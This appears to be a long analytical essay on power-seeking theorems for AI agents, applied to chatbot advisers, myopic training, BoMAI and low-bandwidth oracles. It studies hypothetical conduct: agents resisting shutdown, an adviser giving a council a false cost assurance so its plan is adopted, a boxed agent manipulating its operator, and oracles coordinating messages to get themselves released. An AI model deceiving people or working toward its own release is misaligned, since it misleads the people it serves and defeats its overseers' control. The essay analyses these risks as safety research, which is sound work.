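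Turner accepted that anyone can add such a logger, and that instrumental convergence then disappears for most reward functions on the enlarged states. But he denied that the logger changes what agents with the old goals do. Each reward function from the original environment has a counterpart in the new one that doesn't depend on the log and makes the same actions optimal. So if avoiding shutdown was optimal for most of the old reward functions, it still is. The enlarged environment also has a vast number of new reward functions that do depend on the log, and these far outnumber the old ones.

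He explained why the new ones have no common tendency. With a log, it is easy to make any sequence of actions optimal by giving a reward of 1 if the log begins with that sequence and 0 otherwise. He quoted a remark by Rohin Shah, one of his co-authors on the theorems, that every policy maximises some utility function of this kind. For example, a robot that only twitches is a perfect maximiser if each twitch scores 1 and anything else scores 0. Turner challenged ofer to do something similar without a log, by writing a reward function on the states of Pac-Man, with γ close to 1, for which an optimal player starts by circling the maze counterclockwise. He said such reward functions provably exist but seem harder to specify.

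ofer asked what was so special about the log. Suppose the agent controls a robot in a room with a security camera, and the recording is part of the state. Then the recording does the logger's work, with no magic involved. Turner saw a difference. Once the robot has been destroyed, the camera has nothing of the agent's to record, so the usual argument for avoiding destruction applies. The logger goes on writing down the agent's choices "even if the agent has been literally blown up".

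In reply, ofer replaced the destroyed robot with one locked inside a box. It can still move, and something in the box still records its movements, but it can't affect anything outside. If the box is small enough, the robot is almost as powerless as a destroyed one, yet its later actions still lead to different states. The argument doesn't need a separate log, only that one could work out all past actions from any state the agent can reach. This always holds in a deterministic world whose laws also run backwards, unless two different actions have exactly the same effect. ofer thought it plausible that it holds in complicated environments that resemble the real world.

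By this stage ofer and Turner agreed about most of the mathematics. ofer had conceded that arguments for instrumental convergence can't apply to every reward function, and had taken the blame for a misunderstanding caused by describing the chatbot's state first as text and later as the whole world. Turner had conceded that POWER is constant in ofer's trees. He also admitted that an earlier version of the paper was wrong to say that actions with more control over the future are "always" favoured, after ofer produced a small environment where most reward functions favour immediately leaving the state with the highest POWER.

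Turner and ofer did not settle which reward functions should count. In ofer's view, a log that makes up a tiny part of the world shouldn't be able to change a property of "most objectives", and if it does, the definition of "most" is wrong. Turner thought the log's size was irrelevant. He cared that the state divides neatly into a record of actions and everything else, which isn't true of ordinary objects. He called the camera example interesting, said he felt that his points weren't getting across, and ended his part of the discussion.

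### Scoring actions, observations or states

Turner later recast the disagreement as a comparison of three kinds of goal. In his test case, an agent views a grid of black and white pixels through a webcam and picks one pixel to flip at each of fifty steps. If it picks the first pixel at the first step, it "dies", and from then on nothing it does affects what it sees. If it starts with any other pixel, it keeps control to the end. Turner asks whether most goals favour starting with the second pixel over the first.

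Suppose first that a goal may depend on the agent's whole observation history, the sequence of everything it sees. Starting with the first pixel leads to a single history. Starting with the second leaves 49 free choices, each among the 10,000 pixels of a 100 by 100 grid, so it can lead to 10¹⁹⁶ different histories. By the scaling law, all but one in about 10¹⁹⁶ members of every orbit favour staying alive or are indifferent. In Turner's comparison, two atoms picked at random from the universe are far more likely to be the same atom than a goal picked at random is to favour death.

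Suppose the goal depends instead on the action-observation history, which also records what the agent does. A dead agent can still try to flip pixels, and the history records its attempts even though it sees nothing change. There are as many possible series of attempts after death as there are series of flips in life, so both first moves lead to equally many histories. Swapping the two halves of the tree turns every utility function that strictly favours life into one that strictly favours death, so the orbits split evenly. Turner says that optimal behaviour for such goals will tend to look like random twitching.

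The third kind of goal is an ordinary reward function on states. Turner uses a grid of 2 by 2 pixels, treats the last thing the agent sees as a state it stays in forever, and judges the policy by its average reward, so only the final picture counts. He counts sixteen possible final pictures for the living agent and one for the dead agent, so for at least 16/17 of every orbit, staying alive is at least as good as dying. This share is slightly too high. An agent that must flip exactly one pixel at every step can end on only half of the pictures, because the number of flips is fixed, and the share becomes 8/9. If the whole observation history counts, the living agent has 4⁴⁹ possible histories on the same grid, about 3 × 10²⁹.

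Turner found no instrumental convergence for utilities over action-observation histories, strong convergence for utilities over observation histories, and moderate convergence for rewards on states. He derived this for deterministic environments. In stochastic environments, he also expected no interesting tendency for action-observation histories, though he added that the details of the randomness would matter.

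In the pixel environment, each flip shows on the screen, so a living agent can see which actions it has taken. Only death hides its actions, so many different things a dead agent might do count as the same outcome, while everything a living agent does still counts separately. This loss of information produces the tendency to avoid death. Turner took the comparison to suggest that convergent incentives come from caring about one's observations or the state of the world, not about one's own actions.

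He also noted that the first two kinds of goal can coincide. If the agent's next observation always includes its latest action, the observation history contains the action history, and the strong convergence disappears. This applies to language models, because a model's input at each turn includes its own earlier messages. A utility function over all of a model's input is therefore a utility function over transcripts.

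The same comparison applies to ofer's world with reversible laws. Turner agreed that an agent that sees the whole state of a reversible, deterministic world is essentially in the same position as an agent with an action log. If the agent sees only part of the state, reversibility isn't enough to remove the tendency. The strings that the adviser writes after the reader has left may well leave traces in the atoms of a computer screen, but they are all equivalent under a goal that depends only on the reader's replies.

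### The three turns counted again

The count for the same three-turn adviser changes if the score depends only on the reader's replies. All four transcripts that begin with "nursery" then become one outcome, because the reader answers each of them with silence. The four that begin with "home" remain separate outcomes, because the reader replies "ready" and then either "pruned" or "sprayed" on each of the remaining two turns. This makes five possible histories of replies. If each gets an independent uniform utility, each is equally likely to have the highest, so the best history follows "home" in 4/5 of cases.

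If the score depends only on the final reply, three outcomes remain: silence, "pruned" and "sprayed". The adviser can get either of the last two by keeping the reader, so "home" is optimal with probability 2/3. If the score depends only on whether the reader is still there at the end, two outcomes remain, one for each first answer, and the probability returns to 1/2. This is Adam's version of Pac-Man with three states.

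| What the score depends on | Outcomes after "nursery" | Outcomes after "home" | Share favouring "home" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole transcript | 4 | 4 | 1/2 |
| The reader's three replies | 1 | 4 | 4/5 |
| The final reply | 1 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Whether the reader is still there | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |

The share of reward functions that favour keeping the reader rises and then falls as the reward depends on less of the conversation. Leaving out the adviser's own words merges outcomes only on the "nursery" side, which raises the share. Leaving out the details of the replies merges outcomes on the "home" side, which lowers it. So there is no general rule that a coarser reward function makes power-seeking more or less common.

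Counting orbits gives the same shares. Five different utilities can be assigned to the five reply histories in 120 ways. Silence gets the highest utility in 24 of these, and a history with a reader in it gets the highest in the other 96. For the three final replies, the six possible assignments split two against four, as they did for the three endings of Pac-Man.

The third row leaves out everything before the end, as long-run average reward does. If the rewards for the three replies are added up instead, the advantage of "home" shrinks. Leaving earns the reward for silence three times. Staying earns the reward for "ready", which the adviser cannot control, and then twice the better of the rewards for "pruned" and "sprayed". With independent uniform rewards, the probability that staying earns more equals its average reward per turn, which is (1/2 + 2/3 + 2/3)/3 = 11/18, or about 61 per cent.

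Turner's answer to the action logger is easy to check on these numbers. Adding a log of everything the adviser writes does not remove the reward functions that depend only on the final reply, and two-thirds of those still favour "home". They give one number to all four "nursery" transcripts, a second to both transcripts in which the reader ends by reporting "pruned", and a third to the two that end in "sprayed". But a reward function chosen at random for the eight transcripts will almost never have that pattern, and among all such reward functions, half favour "home".

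The first row also assumes that the log keeps growing after the reader leaves. If the conversation ends at that point, "nursery" is a complete transcript by itself. There is then one outcome on that side and four on the other, so 4/5 of the reward functions favour keeping the reader, even though the reward depends on every word. ofer's question about the closed browser window concerns this case. In an ordinary chat service, the model produces text when a user sends it a message, so the transcript ends when the user leaves for good. The tree with equal branches describes a system that someone has set to keep writing after the reader has gone. For ordinary chat, treating the transcript as the state doesn't remove the tendency to favour keeping the reader.

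### Counting the goals that someone might set

The even split among transcript rewards holds across a strange collection of goals, nearly all of which assign unrelated numbers to transcripts that differ by a comma. An adviser that is optimal for one of these goals produces whichever sequence of strings happened to get the highest number, and most such sequences would look like noise. No developer wants that adviser or could write out the numbers that define its goal.

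Turner said much the same to ofer. People's goals for a system are highly structured, so he still expected instrumental convergence in practice, even in environments where it vanishes for unstructured reward functions. As a first approximation, he suggested a simplicity prior, which gives more weight to reward functions with shorter descriptions. ofer had proposed something similar from the start, but Turner doubted that simplicity would have the effect ofer wanted, because plenty of simple reward functions depend on the log. ofer replied that these are a very small fraction of all the reward functions that depend on it.

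For the adviser, a reward function described as "score 1 if the last reply is 'pruned'" favours keeping the reader, while the equally short "score 1 if the first answer is 'nursery'" favours losing the reader. Whether more short descriptions favour keeping the reader or losing the reader depends partly on the language they are written in, and the theorems don't settle it. Under a simplicity prior, the reward functions in an orbit no longer count equally, and a partner that takes twenty more bits to describe has about a millionth of the weight. Having many partners doesn't help by itself, because telling n of them apart takes about log₂ n bits each, which cancels the advantage of their number.

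A good way to judge whether the theorems apply to a particular answer-only system is to look at how its developers score it. If the score depends on what readers do afterwards, such as whether they buy something, come back or report that the advice worked, then anything the system might write after the reader has left counts as the same outcome, so keeping the reader tends to leave more outcomes open. If the score depends on the text itself, such as whether each answer matches a reference answer, the system can earn it without any reader, as long as it keeps receiving questions. Many real scores mix the two. A reader's rating, for example, depends both on the answer's wording and on the reader still being there to give it.

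## Does the system have to look beyond the present answer?

If an adviser's score depends on the reader's replies, keeping the reader in the conversation can leave more outcomes open. But the adviser can reach most of those outcomes only through later answers. An adviser scored only on the next reply gains nothing from them, however many there are. So the length of time the score covers matters both in the theorems and in the training of real answering systems.

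### Closing an account

Suppose a reader asks an adviser how to close an account with an online service. The adviser can give the instructions, after which the reader closes the account for good, or ask what went wrong, after which the reader comes back with another question. In the second case, the adviser's next answer settles the reader permanently on one of k subscription plans. The rewards depend only on the reader's situation, so the states are *asking*, *closed*, *question* and the k plans.

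Let c be the reward of *closed*, q the reward of *question*, and M the highest reward among the plans. Closing earns c at every step, for a total of c/(1 − γ). Keeping the reader earns q once and M from then on, for a total of q + γM/(1 − γ). Multiplying both totals by 1 − γ shows that keeping the reader is better when

(1 − γ)q + γM > c.

With independent uniform rewards, the left side is always between 0 and 1, and the chance that c falls below any such number is the number itself. The share of reward functions that favour keeping the reader is therefore the average of the left side. Since q is 1/2 on average and the largest of k draws is k/(k + 1), this comes to

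(1 − γ)/2 + γk/(k + 1).

For k = 4 the share is 50 per cent at γ = 0, 65 per cent at γ = 0.5 and 77 per cent at γ = 0.9, and it tends to 80 per cent as γ approaches 1. The even split at γ = 0 doesn't depend on k. Turner and colleagues point out that an optimal policy at that discount rate goes to the next state with the highest reward, and *closed* and *question* are equally likely to be that state. With a single plan the share is 50 per cent at every discount rate, because even a far-sighted adviser has no later choice to make.

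POWER, by contrast, does not change with γ as long as γ is positive. It is 1/2 at *closed*, where nothing more can happen, and k/(k + 1) at *question*. At γ = 0.01 and k = 4, keeping the reader still leads to a POWER of 4/5 instead of 1/2, but it is optimal for only 50.3 per cent of reward functions. POWER is a normalised average of later rewards only, so it measures how well the adviser could do later, however little those rewards affect its score. A short-sighted adviser that keeps the reader therefore gains POWER, but it would do almost as well on average over these reward functions by closing the account.

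### Why a farewell message changes the proof

Proposition 6.9, the result about actions that holds at any discount rate, doesn't cover this choice, for the same reason it didn't cover the choice between referral and treatment. Closing reaches a permanent state in one step, while keeping the reader takes two steps to reach one, so no path that keeps the reader is a copy of the closing path.

The conclusion is false here, not just unproven. With γ = 0.5 and four plans, the rewards 0, 0.9, 0.99, 0.999, 0.9999 and 1 can be assigned to *closed*, *question* and the plans in 720 ways. Closing is optimal in 384 of them and keeping the reader in 336. In the 360 assignments where *closed* has a higher reward than *question*, the loss at *question* is too large for the best plan to make up. Closing also wins in the 24 assignments where *question* has the highest reward and *closed* the second highest,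 because every plan then has a lower reward than *closed*. Closing wins more often because nearly all these rewards are close to 1, so a choice of four plans adds little, and the adviser has to pass through *question* whatever its reward. Most orbits of uniformly drawn rewards are more favourable to keeping the reader, so the overall share can still be 65 per cent.

Now suppose the reader receives a farewell message before the account closes, and this message is a separate state with its own reward. Both paths now take two steps. If we swap *farewell* with *question*, and *closed* with any plan, the closing path becomes one of the paths that keep the reader. The adviser can't return to *asking* after closing, and it can reach the later states only through the answers being compared, so the proposition's other conditions also hold. Therefore, no orbit favours closing at any discount rate.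 With independent uniform rewards and four plans, the share that favours keeping the reader rises from 65 to about 71 per cent at γ = 0.5, and from 77 to about 80 per cent at γ = 0.9.

The farewell message leaves POWER unchanged at 1/2 on one side and 4/5 on the other, and it gives the adviser no new ability. It only adds a temporary state to the closing side to match the one on the other side, but that is enough to determine whether a theorem applies.

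At average reward, rewards in temporary states no longer count, so Theorem 6.13 covers the graph with or without the farewell. Closing leads to one long-run outcome and keeping the reader leads to k, and swapping *closed* with any plan gives the copy the theorem requires. By Turner and Tadepalli's scaling law, at least k/(k + 1) of every orbit weakly favours keeping the reader. In the orbit that favoured closing at γ = 0.5, closing is now optimal in only 144 of the 720 assignments.

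### When the score stops after one answer

Besides using a discount rate, developers can limit how far ahead a system looks by ending the episode, the stretch of interaction over which they add up the rewards. If an episode in the account example lasts T steps and all of them count equally, closing earns Tc and keeping the reader earns q + (T − 1)M. Dividing both by T gives the same comparison as before, with 1 − 1/T in place of γ. The share is therefore 65 per cent for an episode of two steps and 77 per cent for an episode of ten.

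If the episode ends after a single answer, the adviser never chooses a plan. Each answer leads to a finished state with one reward and no further choice. With independent uniform rewards, every such state has a POWER of 1/2, so no answer leads to more POWER than another. The best answer is the one with the highest reward, and if the only outcomes are *closed* and *question*, each is best half the time.

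A single answer can still have large effects, for example if it contains a plan that people carry out. Those effects can change the system's score only if the score is determined after they occur. If a rater scores the answer right after reading it, later events can't change the score. But if the score is the amount the reader spends over the following year, the reward depends on a year of consequences even though the episode contains only one answer.

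### A proof about an agent in a sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes a theoretical agent designed around this idea, called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence). Its actions are strings of text on a screen, and a human operator types back a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. The agent and the operator are in a sealed room, and opening the door ends the episode. The agent chooses its answers only to maximise its reward in the current episode, which can contain many answers but has a time limit.

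The argument for BoMAI's safety is that it can affect the outside world only through the operator, after the operator leaves. By then BoMAI has received all the reward it is trying to maximise, so gaining power outside can't raise that reward.

The difficulty is that the agent has to learn how the world works. Cohen and colleagues consider an agent that is unsure whether its reward is what the operator types or what a memory cell in the computer eventually contains. As long as nobody has tampered with the memory, both hypotheses fit everything the agent has seen. Under the second, it might get more reward by tricking the operator into starting a process outside that changes the cell. An agent that planned on the second hypothesis would have an incentive to influence the outside world, even though its real situation gives it none.

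To rule this out, BoMAI starts with a bias against world-models that need a lot of memory to predict what happens during an episode. A model in which the reward depends on outside events needs more memory, because it has to track those events as well as the room. If the reward depends only on the room, the model doesn't have to update the outside world until the episode is over. BoMAI plans with the model it currently considers most probable.

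Their main safety result is a limit theorem. A world-model is "benign" if the rewards it predicts match some real quantity that doesn't depend on outside events caused by the agent's actions in the same episode. As the penalty on memory becomes more severe, the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only benign models approaches 1. The proof assumes that:

- the true environment is among the models BoMAI considers from the start;
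- every sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign needs more memory during an episode than the true one;
- nobody has tampered with the computer running the algorithm.

The argument depends mostly on the assumption about memory. As evidence for it, Cohen and colleagues looked at agents with above-median scores on a public leaderboard of reinforcement-learning tasks, and found that those for larger environments used more memory. This supports the idea that modelling a bigger system takes more memory, but it doesn't test the claim about rewards and the outside world.

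They also prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor, whom it consults less and less often. So an inability to do useful work doesn't explain its limited ambitions. But nobody could run the algorithm, because it would have to simulate the whole world along with many alternatives. They also offer only informal arguments about how it behaves before the asymptotic limit.

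Inside the room, BoMAI can still seek power over the operator. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it has an incentive to give convincing answers, which are correct only insofar as the operator can tell the difference. They also consider whether it might threaten the operator, and reply that an operator could defeat a threat by doing nothing after leaving. The episode's rules also give BoMAI an incentive to keep the operator in the room. If the door opens early, it gets 0 for every remaining step, so losing the operator early can never help its score and usually hurts it. In the account example, this would be like fixing the reward of *closed* at 0, which would make keeping the reader at least as good for every assignment of the other rewards between 0 and 1. The time limit stops this incentive from reaching past the episode, but the incentive is strong within an episode of many answers.

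An ordinary conversation with a chatbot lacks the sealed room that the proof assumes. A user can follow advice, see what happens and report back ten minutes later in the same conversation. If one reward covers the whole conversation, the outside world can affect that reward while the episode is still running, so the proof no longer applies.

### How far ahead training looks

Developers usually train answering models on human preferences through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare answers, developers train a second model to predict those judgements, and they adjust the answering model so that its answers score higher. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes one prompt and one answer as a complete episode. The reward is for the whole answer, usually without discounting. In the notation used here, the discount rate γ and T are both 1. Because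 there are no later steps for γ to apply to, a value of 1 does not suggest an extremely far-sighted system, as it otherwise would.

Researchers call such a one-step problem a contextual bandit. The learner sees a context, picks an action and gets a reward. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), this description of training has no state space and no transition function. Without transitions, one answer can't lead to a state with more options than another answer would. *One Framework to Rule Them All* (2025) states that this simplification requires the chosen action to have no effect on the next state. That condition holds in training when the prompts come from a fixed list, but it fails after release because what people ask next depends on what the model has just told them.

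A model trained this way looks ahead within an answer, since the opening words affect how good the finished text can be. But its score doesn't improve if the answer makes the reader's next question easier. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) argue in *CollabLLM* that this makes models too passive. In one of their examples, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words, but doesn't say how to treat punctuation or common words. The base model guesses and writes a complete program, while their model asks about these details. A judge of immediate helpfulness prefers the program, although it turns out to be wrong.

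They address this by scoring each answer by what it leads to. After each answer, a second language model plays the user and continues the conversation for a few turns. The reward combines success at the user's task with a judge's rating of how interactive the conversation was, minus a penalty for how much text the user has to read and write. They tested look-aheads of one, two and three turns and found that two gave a good balance between quality and computation. Each answer still gets its own reward, but that reward now depends on later answers too.

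The training made the model ask more questions. On a separate test, it asked for clarification in about 53 per cent of ambiguous cases, up from about 16 per cent before training. It also asked more often when it had no need to, in roughly 28 per cent of unambiguous cases, up from about 10 per cent. Asking a question puts off the reward and leaves a better choice for later, as keeping the reader does in the account example.

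This isn't evidence that the model tries to prolong conversations. The penalty on text discourages this, and the simulated conversations became shorter. In a study with 201 people writing documents, users of the trained model were 17.6 per cent more satisfied and spent 10.4 per cent less time. But participants had to complete at least eight turns, so the study couldn't show whether the model makes people more or less likely to leave early.

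Several projects extend the score to whole conversations. *One Model, All Roles* (2026) describes training in which the model is rewarded at the end for how the conversation turned out, much as a Go program is rewarded for winning the game. *MIMESIS* (2026) has a model hold complete conversations with a simulated user and rewards it for the task. Its models also receive the output of software tools, so they aren't strictly answer-only. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), an assistant learns to maximise a simulated user's average rating over all turns. An extra turn raises that average only if it is rated above the average so far, but it would almost always raise a sum of positive ratings. Two developers who train on conversations of the same length can therefore give their models quite different incentives to keep the user talking.

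The reward in these setups stops at the end of a conversation, but the conversation's effects can last longer. If a chat service stores notes about a reader, today's answer changes what the model knows next week. A model scored on each conversation separately gains nothing from writing notes that only help later, but it would gain if one score covered both conversations. *One Model, All Roles* describes a smaller-scale example of this in MemAgent, an earlier system that reads a long document in pieces and updates its notes after each one. The only reward comes at the end and depends on whether the notes help it answer a question, so training favours notes that are useful later. The same method applied to a series of conversations would make the system look ahead across all of them.

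### Short-sighted objectives and far-sighted behaviour

Scoring a system only on the present step doesn't guarantee that it will be short-sighted. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, studied learners that could improve their future scores by changing the situations they would face. In their terms, an incentive is present if some behaviour would raise the learner's performance. An incentive that is present is hidden if the learning method wouldn't find that behaviour even with unlimited training. Setting γ to 0 is meant to hide the incentive to invest in the future.

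They tested this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current reward by 1/2 and lowers the next step's reward by 1. An agent with γ = 0 should therefore defect every time, even though an agent that always cooperates ends up with more reward. Simple learners that adjusted their behaviour directly according to the immediate reward learned to defect.

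The result changed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which trains many learners side by side and, at intervals, replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of learners from the best-performing fifth. They judged each learner by its reward on the last step of the interval. A habitual cooperator gets 0 on that step and a habitual defector gets −1/2, so the selection favours cooperators, although each learner's own training pushes it towards defection. Large populations often ended up cooperating.

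Cooperation emerged partly because the selection works over a longer period than the training inside it. But it also appeared when selection took place after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the method also exploits a correlation, since a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated a moment ago and is now receiving the benefit. They found the same effect without selection in Q-learning, a standard method that estimates how much each action is worth. Their learner had γ = 0 and rarely changed its behaviour, so most of its experience of cooperating came just after it had cooperated. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time.

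As a remedy, they moved learners between copies of the environment, so that one learner's investment benefited another. This brought cooperation down to nearly the level of the simple learners in most settings, though cooperation still reached about 20 per cent with ten learners and selection at every step. The remedy didn't work well in their other experiment, a simulated news service where recommendations changed what users liked and which users came back. Selecting recommenders for accuracy made them accurate sooner, and users' interests and the mix of users also shifted faster. The extra shift appeared only among recommenders more than 60 per cent accurate.

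The experiments used very small systems. The agent in the dilemma had a single adjustable number, and the news simulation was built so that recommendations would change the users. The results show that a short-sighted objective can fail to produce short-sighted behaviour, but not how often this happens in language models.

An answering model could face similar selection after training. Suppose a company trains several versions on single answers, releases each to its own group of regular users, and keeps the version with the highest ratings after a month. A version whose early answers made users easier to please would have an advantage, even though its training never rewarded this. Developers who retrain the scoring model on user data also create what *The Alignment Ceiling* (2023) describes as a second feedback loop. One would need to know how developers choose between versions, as well as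 how they score each answer, to find out how far ahead an answer-only system has been optimised to look.

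## Does it matter how many answers are possible?

The theorems favour whichever side has more options, but the options in the proofs are outcomes, so two answers that lead to the same outcome count as one. A system that can write any 100-character message using 26 letters and a space has about 10¹⁴³ possible answers, but that number alone doesn't show how strongly the theorems apply to it.

### Many strings, few outcomes

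Suppose a system chooses among N answers at each of T turns, and the reader always reacts to the same conversation in the same way. Conversations can then differ only through the system's choices, so at most Nᵀ histories are possible. If the reader can react in only K ways at each turn, and the reward depends only on the reactions, the reward function can distinguish at most Kᵀ histories, however large N is. If the reward depends only on the last reaction, it can distinguish at most K.

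For example, a reader with a sick apple tree might either prune it or spray it. Suppose the adviser knows a thousand ways to recommend pruning and only one way to recommend spraying. There are still only two outcomes, and if their rewards are drawn independently from the same uniform distribution, each is best half the time.

This follows from the definitions. Turner and colleagues call two actions equivalent if they lead to the same next states with the same probabilities. Equivalent actions allow the same visit lists, and a set contains each list only once. If the reward function could distinguish the thousand wordings, pruning would be best in 1,000 of 1,001 cases, but most of those cases would differ only in which wording the reward function favoured.

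The number of strings does matter for a system that picks strings at random, because it would recommend pruning almost every time. Turner and Tadepalli distinguish picking a string at random from picking an outcome at random, just as turning a steering wheel at random is different from driving to a randomly chosen destination. An optimal adviser picks neither strings nor outcomes at random. If spraying has the higher reward, the adviser gives the one answer that leads to spraying.

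### How quickly the majority grows

The scaling law's minimum share, n/(n + 1) for n copies, rises quickly at first:

| Copies of the smaller set (n) | Share that weakly favours the larger set | Share that strictly favours the smaller set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | at least 50% | at most 50% |
| 2 | at least 66.7% | at most 33.3% |
| 9 | at least 90% | at most 10% |
| 99 | at least 99% | at most 1% |

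These shares depend on the relative size of the two sets, not their absolute size. Two outcomes against one give the same minimum as 200 against 100. If the numbers don't divide evenly, the bound is slightly too low. In *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets*, a post on the scaling law, Turner gives the example of 51 outcomes against two. The larger set contains 25 copies of the smaller one, which guarantees 25/26, but he conjectures that the true minimum is 51/53. That figure is easy to check when the agent can bring about each outcome with certainty and only the final outcome earns a reward, because if the 53 rewards all differ, each outcome gets the highest one equally often.

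Turner's example in that post is a choice between taking candy and waiting, where waiting leads to either chocolate or a hug. Waiting is best for two-thirds of the reward assignments. A commenter pointed out that splitting only the candy into two kinds changes this fraction. They worried that people who model one part of the world in detail and another part roughly will find most of the value in the part they know better. Turner agreed, and said this was why he had called his account only the start of a theory.

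### One answer that people carry out

A system that gives only one answer has no later answers to keep available. But people may still do very different things depending on what that answer is.

Suppose a town council asks a system how to deal with flooding in a street, and the operators switch the system off for good once it has answered. If the answer is dull, the council files it and the street goes on flooding. If it contains a convincing plan, the council carries it out, and the town gets one of nine things, such as a drain, a pump or a flood wall. If these ten outcomes all have different utilities, continued flooding has the highest utility in a tenth of the possible assignments. In the other nine-tenths, the best answer is one that the council carries out.

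The scaling law applies here, with n as the number of outcomes that carried-out answers can reach for each outcome that filed answers can reach. It applies even though the system never acts again, because a single answer both persuades the council to act and determines what it does. In the account example, the adviser needed a second answer to choose a subscription plan.

No answer leads to more POWER than another, as in any episode of one answer. Most utilities do not favour any particular plan either, since each of the nine plans is best in a tenth of the assignments, as often as filing is. Most utilities share only the requirement that the council act on the answer. This can still affect what the system writes. If the council will adopt a plan only after reading a false assurance about its cost, an optimal system gives that assurance in nine-tenths of the assignments, whichever plan it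 proposes.

The argument assumes that utility depends on the state of the town after the council acts. It could instead depend on the rating a council member gives an answer right after reading it. If dull and convincing answers can each earn every possible rating, both kinds can reach the same outcomes, so no utility over ratings favours either kind. If all nine plans stop the flooding and utility depends only on whether the street floods, there are two outcomes and the assignments split evenly.

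The argument also assumes that the wording of the answer doesn't affect the utility. Nearly all possible messages are gibberish, which a council would file or throw away. If the utility could give a different value to each message in the council's archive, there would be far more outcomes in which the council files the answer than in which it acts on it, and most utilities would favour an answer that nobody acts on. In *MDPs are not subjective*, Turner accepted the same reversal for Pac-Man's deaths.

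Ties weaken the result further. Suppose the utility is 1 for nine of the ten outcomes and 0 for the remaining one. If the 0 falls on filing, carrying out a plan is strictly better. In the other nine cases, filing is as good as the best plans. All ten assignments weakly favour an answer that the council carries out, as the scaling law requires, but nine give the system no reason to prefer such an answer. A goal that many outcomes satisfy equally well therefore creates much less pressure to get people to act.

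The count is the same whether the nine plans would transform the town or only change the colour of a drainpipe. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that there is at least some truth in the idea that power is useful for many goals, but that this idea may not predict much, because an agent's options can't always be ranked by power without substantive information about its final goals. According to the paper, the idea is likely to predict more for agents with a good chance of attaining absolute power. An adviser to a town council is far from having such a chance.

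### When the actions are letters

One can also apply the theorems within a single answer. Language models write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token counts as an action, ending the text corresponds to shutdown, because the system can't add anything afterwards.

Take a system that can write only the letters *a* and *b*, can stop whenever it likes, and must stop after three letters. There are 15 finished strings: the empty one, two with one letter, four with two and eight with three. Suppose each finished string has an independent uniform reward and nothing earlier counts. Stopping at once is then best for 1 in 15 reward assignments, and writing all three letters is best for 8 in 15. With γ close to 1, the numbers at each stage are:

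| Letters written | Finished strings still possible | POWER | Share for which writing on is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 15/16 | 14/15 |
| 1 | 7 | 7/8 | 6/7 |
| 2 | 3 | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 1 | 1/2 | no choice left |

The example satisfies the conditions of Theorem 6.13, so optimal systems tend to delay ending the text. With 27 characters and a limit of 100, a full-length text would be best for about 96 per cent of reward assignments. If the rewards were chosen at random, the best text would almost always be gibberish.

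None of this concerns power over people, because the model contains no readers. Suppose a reader prunes a tree after reading *ab* and does nothing after reading any of the other 14 strings. If the reward depends only on what the reader does, there are two outcomes. Doing nothing has the higher reward for half of the reward functions, and the empty string is enough to produce it. Stopping immediately is therefore optimal for 1/2 of reward functions, up from 1/15.

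Turner and Tadepalli draw a similar distinction in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where two ways of scoring the game produce opposite tendencies. At the start, the player can move up, down, left or right, or jump. If the reward depends on which of these five actions comes first, at least four-fifths of every orbit weakly favours something other than down. If the reward instead depends on what is on the screen a thousand steps later, and the player dies unless it goes down the ladder, most reward functions favour going down, because a living player can reach far more screens.

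Turner and Tadepalli consider a system less worrying, but also less useful, if changing its parameters redirects only its choice of actions and not its choice of final outcomes. A system rewarded for the strings of letters it produces is of this kind. The length of a text would give a system power over readers only if longer texts could get readers to do things that shorter ones can't, as a detailed plan might.

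### Short lists of permitted answers

If the number of outcomes matters, one precaution is to allow the system very few answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, call such a system a low-bandwidth oracle. Its designers give it a list of answers to choose from, after removing any that might lead to its release. In the extreme case, it answers a single question with yes or no. For more general questions, the designers might estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only messages shorter than that.

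The case for the short list rests on deliberately worst-case assumptions, not on a count of reward functions. It assumes that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, that it gets its highest possible reward for escaping, and that at least one possible answer would eventually lead people to let it out. Such an oracle will choose that answer whether there are ten alternatives or ten million, so safety depends on whether the answer is on the list.

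A short list of possible answers also limits the size of the majority of reward functions. If the system gives one of four answers and the reader always reacts to a given answer in the same way, there are at most four outcomes, so the largest possible ratio is three to one and the scaling law guarantees a share of at most three-quarters. For a single yes or no, it guarantees only one half. But a short list doesn't limit the effect of an answer, which could be large if, for example, the question is whether to open a dam.

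Some of Armstrong and O'Rourke's examples are designed to have large effects. In one, the system picks the most promising research project from a list. The funders pay for that project and another chosen at random, and they reward the system according to how much better its choice turns out. The funders would act on any answer the system could give, so there is no group of answers that would merely be filed and that the others could outnumber.

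In another example, the system names the company whose shares will do best over the next week, and its reward depends on where that company ranks. Like the stock-market forecast that Rubi and Johannes describe, this answer can make itself true. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer is the same whether or not anyone hears it. They think the worst questions are those where naming an unlikely result can make it likely.

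The precaution can also fail when the system answers several questions. Suppose the designers are confident that all 32 five-bit messages are safe, but they want to ask a question with 1,024 possible answers. They could get the first five bits of the answer from one oracle and the last five from another. Each half would be a message they consider safe, but some of the 1,024 combinations might be dangerous. Each oracle could supply half of a message that gets them both released, unless the designers can check the first half and settle the first oracle's reward before asking the second.

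A single oracle scored over several questions could do the same thing by itself. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore consider it crucial that the system care only about the reward for its next answer.

### Spelling out a plan with yes and no

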